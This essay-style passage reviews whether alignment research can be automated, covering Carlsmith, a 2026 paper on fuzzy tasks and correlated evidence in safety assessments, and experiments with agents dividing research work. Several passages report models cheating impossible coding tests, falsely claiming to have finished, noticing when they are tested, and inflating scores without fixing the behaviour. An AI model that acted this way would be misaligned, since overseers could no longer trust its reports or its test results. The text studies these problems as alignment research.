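Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process behind it. A person can read an argument and decide whether it is sound, or decide whether to trust the system that produced it, perhaps because the system has done well on similar questions with known answers or because researchers understand how it works. Decomposition mainly helps with judging outputs, since it breaks an argument into steps that a person can assess. Judging the process could cover work that nobody can break up, but only if good performance on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't.

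One commenter on the essay doubted that the empirical part is as easy to check as it looks. They had found two published figures for how long some of the brain's chemical messengers take to be reabsorbed, one about ten times the other. Repeating the two experiments would reproduce both figures. The commenter thought the real explanation was that one of the experiments relied on an unstated and false assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, further experiments can probably test it. The commenter then pointed out that a person can usually check an AI's report that a paper is missing an important idea, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing.

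Carlsmith considered this a problem for automating any science, and expected commercial pressure to help solve it. He was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than other fields. The commenter's asymmetry may be one, because concluding that an AI system is safe largely means concluding that nothing important is missing. Carlsmith thought it very possible that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than research on making it safe. He was still cautiously optimistic that developers could build AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts without first needing major conceptual advances they couldn't test.

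### Fuzzy tasks and the overall safety assessment

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop the worry about checking into a detailed argument. They wrote it at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Copies of each agent work with human researchers on how to align the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, from all the evidence, of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

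The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

Their argument depends on which kinds of task the assessment involves. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't specify exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but they can reliably say whether it does. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century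 physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

Alignment research contains many tasks like this because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. They rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately made to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what these results imply about the real system. Even work that looks well defined involves such judgements. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what happens.

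Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments and a better theory forced them to. In alignment, researchers might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after developers had deployed a dangerous system. Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

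The paper's evidence about existing models is suggestive but indirect. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These results show that training can produce a model that fakes success, but not that reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

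### Subtasks that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to train agents on tasks that people can supervise and hope that their ability carries over, which raises the difficulty already noted for judging the process. The other is decomposition, and they see two problems with it. The first is that splitting a fuzzy task may leave fuzzy pieces. For example, one subquestion in a safety assessment might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about the answer even though the question is short and specific, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Iterated amplification, debate and similar methods assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly.

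Bowkis and colleagues concede that decomposition is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They say it is an open question whether this is true of the relevant alignment research. Their condition is close to Christiano's low bar for amplification, which requires only that a group do better than one of its members. Such an improvement is enough for another round of training, but a safety assessment used to decide whether to deploy a powerful system needs a final estimate that is roughly right.

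### Evidence that fails together

The second problem is how to combine the pieces. In a debate, the pieces are steps in a deductive argument, so if every step holds, the conclusion does too. In a safety assessment, the pieces are probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence makes scheming very unlikely. If they all rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, all ten may be wrong.

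An invented example shows how much a shared false assumption can matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. A safe model passes each of ten tests, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, so ten passes leave about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests share a false assumption that lets every schemer pass all of them. Ten passes then leave about a 17% chance that the model is scheming. One such assumption might be that models behave the same way in tests as they do in use. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in Toronto that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested", and that systems already adjust their behaviour to suit the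 evaluator.

If f is the chance that the shared assumption is false, a schemer passes all ten tests with probability

s = f + (1 − f)/1,024,

and the chance that a model which has passed them is scheming is s/(1 + s). With f = 20%, this is about 17%. Ninety more tests of the same kind would barely change it, because they would share the same weakness. One further test that didn't depend on the assumption, and that a schemer would pass half the time, would lower it to about 9%.

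In this example, ten people could each check one test, correctly confirm that the model passed, and report this to someone who then reaches a conclusion that is wrong by a factor of more than 150. Errors that build up in a tree are different, because they require at least one wrong answer. The person at the top can also ask what assumption the ten tests share and how likely it is to be false. That is a smaller question than whether the model is safe, so decomposition does help. But the answer is a fuzzy judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. If one expert puts f at 5% and another at 50%, their estimates of the chance of scheming will be about 5% and 33%.

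The person also has to think of the question. Bowkis and colleagues note that some of the links between papers will be unknown, and that a group of papers may be linked even when no two of them are. Three statements about a toss of two fair coins are linked in this way: the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two coins match. Knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help you guess whether another is, but if you know about any two, you can work out the third. A team that compared research papers two at a time could miss such a link. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't do so fail at once.

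Evidence from a few key papers would be easier to combine into an assessment, but if an AI agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. Safety engineers in other fields use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, though a diagram can only include connections someone has thought of.

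### Tests that could settle the question

Several of the paper's proposals would test the decomposition assumption more directly than further argument can. To see whether a method improves judgement on hard-to-supervise tasks, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the judges don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research problems solved after the AI model's training cutoff. Researchers could give non-experts tasks of the first kind, with complicated links between pieces of evidence, and measure how much each way of dividing the work helps them. Researchers could also test whether agents correctly predict correlated events, the skill needed to combine evidence.

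In another proposed test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with an agent's help. The test would show which kinds of error the second team misses. It resembles Christiano's suggestion that one AI search another's work for flaws. Bowkis and colleagues also propose training agents to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. They would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer results to check and combine, although a high score would not show that the original conclusions were true.

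The proposals reflect some hope that the problem can be solved, and Irving at least is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. When the two debated in August 2026, Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Success on the proposed tests would give Irving's side only limited support, because the tests rely on answers that experts already know, and no such answer exists for a safety assessment of a system more capable than its assessors. Someone would still have to judge whether a method that helps novices reach the level of experts would also help experts go beyond it.

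## What experiments on divided work have found

### The first tests, in 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested their training loop on five small problems with definite answers. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 64 shuffles. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network with 128 one-way links. Such problems split cleanly into smaller questions. For example, to find where an item goes after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it goes after 20, and then where 20 more would take it from there.

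Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program to split the questions and compared the loop with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers. The loop learned all five tasks almost as quickly without being given correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question and combine the subanswers, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The smaller number would matter a great deal if a person had to provide the examples.

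These results show that a model can keep improving by learning from its own assisted answers, at least when tasks are split flawlessly. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

Ought studied that question with volunteers. From September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require a mathematical idea and a working program. Each programmer had ten minutes on a puzzle before passing the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The programmers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and solved four of the 40.

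Chain lengths varied widely. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people, and the longest chain had 41. Those 41 players made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end, probably because ten minutes was too little time to understand such a large program and find the mistake. One participant recalled puzzles where it took a whole turn just to read the problem and the notes on earlier attempts. Turns went better when a previous player had left a self-contained subtask, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. This mildly supports decomposition, although somebody first had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed such a test.

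The organisers warned against firm conclusions. They had not rigorously compared the relay with solo work, and practice might have improved the players' methods. They concluded only that inexperienced relay players were probably less efficient at these puzzles. A relay also differs from the tree in HCH because each player takes over the entire problem and its accumulated notes, not a single subquestion. The relay is therefore weaker evidence against HCH than Wentworth's use of it suggests, but it does show how much of a short turn people can spend catching up. Ought later ran experiments with trees, in 2019.

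### A million steps with the plan supplied

Several workers voting on each line might have caught the relay's bug, and language models make such voting easy to arrange. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and the model chose one move. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and kept asking until one answer led every other by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

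If each answer is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of getting every move right is about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. Errors were close enough to independent for this to work, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

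The prompt included the strategy, so the experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. Meyerson and colleagues have also begun testing agents that propose ways to split a problem and vote on them, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into steps this simple. The HCH tree would have to find its own plan, and on a research question it may be unclear which plan is right even after a vote.

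### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given Anthropic's AI agents a real alignment problem. In this problem, a weak model, the teacher, labels training examples, often wrongly. A stronger model, the student, has to learn as much as it can from those labels. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better.

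The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents also raised their scores in some ways the researchers had not intended.

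The work was divided into large pieces. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as examining the model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. It proposed its own ideas, wrote the code, ran experiments, interpreted the results and posted its findings for the other agents. Unlike a worker with a self-contained subtask, each agent knew the overall goal and pursued it for days.

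The different starting points helped. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed direction made results worse. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow from proposal to analysis did worse than agents with no workflow, because they had to start full-scale training before checking whether an idea's basic premise was true. Agents without a workflow ran small tests first. Giving agents specific ideas in advance also worked much worse than giving them vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. Wen and colleagues did not confirm these findings at full scale, so they are only suggestive. They are consistent with the view that the right way to divide research becomes clear only as the work proceeds.

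The same development runs are relevant to the earlier example of a meeting where only one person knows that an idea has already failed. The agents did best when each had a full local copy of everyone's findings, which isolated workers in a tree don't have. Browsing the copy helped because it turned up results the agents would not have known to search for.

The 0.97 figure should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, which let them adapt their methods to the test. The two authors had also limited themselves to tuning known methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives results on subjects the agents had not worked on. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline for coding. Their second-best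 method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

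Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing, though here a score had already shown which methods were worth understanding. Anthropic chose the problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success, and said most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

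### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and write it up before seeing how it performed. It would then train a small model for about half an hour and send the model to a separate evaluator. The agents proposed 1,601 methods.

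The evaluator used three to five tests and calculated how much the new training had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on each. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on another test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

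The choice of tests mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. When the agents used only one test, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but 2% and −12% on two related tests, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Agents can therefore improve a score without fixing the underlying behaviour, and people had to choose a set of tests that together captured it. The check for side effects was also coarse. The selected methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed because the drops were within the margin of error.

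Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers submitted written proposals and could not revise them after seeing results, whereas the agents could try again many times. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as direct. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would typically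 be about eight points above the true value. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time, resources and incentive.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for six researchers. The first figure averages the results of the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human proposals. When Anthropic compared the best method with the best human proposal, the agents' advantage was only 20%. Both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

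Chen and colleagues tested whether people could contribute by choosing the directions and leaving the rest to agents. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. The two groups performed about equally well. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods, and the results were no better. The benefit of different starting points in April may therefore not apply to every problem.

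Another part of the study resembles the step in Christiano's plan where a slightly weaker system oversees the next one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly ahead of it on a general capability index. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help train a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that specific audit, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

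As in April, the agents took on whole research directions instead of short, self-contained subtasks. They started a fresh session for each new method and relied on a file of notes about what they had already tried, somewhat like a relay. But each session was long enough to develop a complete method, and the next began with a score showing how well that method had worked. Both studies used goals that a score can measure, so nobody had to combine many uncertain judgements into an overall safety assessment. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

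### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both results, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6.

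The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviews mixed the most damaging objections with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When they needed to rethink the experiment, they usually added caveats instead. Finding flaws was not enough, which is a problem for Christiano's suggestion of dividing the checking.

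Two papers are a small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models and more papers.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and Yudkowsky's challenge

The largest example of agents working together comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof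 into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents did not work as an HCH tree. OpenAI gave each group a version of the whole problem, asking some to prove that the equations always have well-behaved solutions and others to disprove this. Agents within a group could talk to one another, and those working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. People also directed the search. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. It later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. OpenAI did not report how far a single agent would have got with the same total computation, so the result does not show how much the collaboration contributed.

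The Navier–Stokes proof does not meet Yudkowsky's challenge, which was to explain how workers who know only arithmetic, and who stop after a day, could invent a method that depends on calculus. OpenAI's agents ran on a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, could consult a stored copy of the internet, and had human mathematics to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. The agents had to find a way to do this while keeping the outside force smooth. That was a great achievement, but we can learn little from it about whether weak workers can together reach ideas far beyond each of them.

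The proof also doesn't address the half of the challenge that concerns alignment, which is whether anyone in the tree understands what the tree is doing. With a proof in Lean, people can know that the theorem is true without understanding or trusting the agents. They only have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine explains. A new way of training neural networks, which Yudkowsky's workers were supposed to invent, would not come with the same assurance. Engineers could measure whether it reduced a network's errors, but they would still need to find out what else the network had learned to do.
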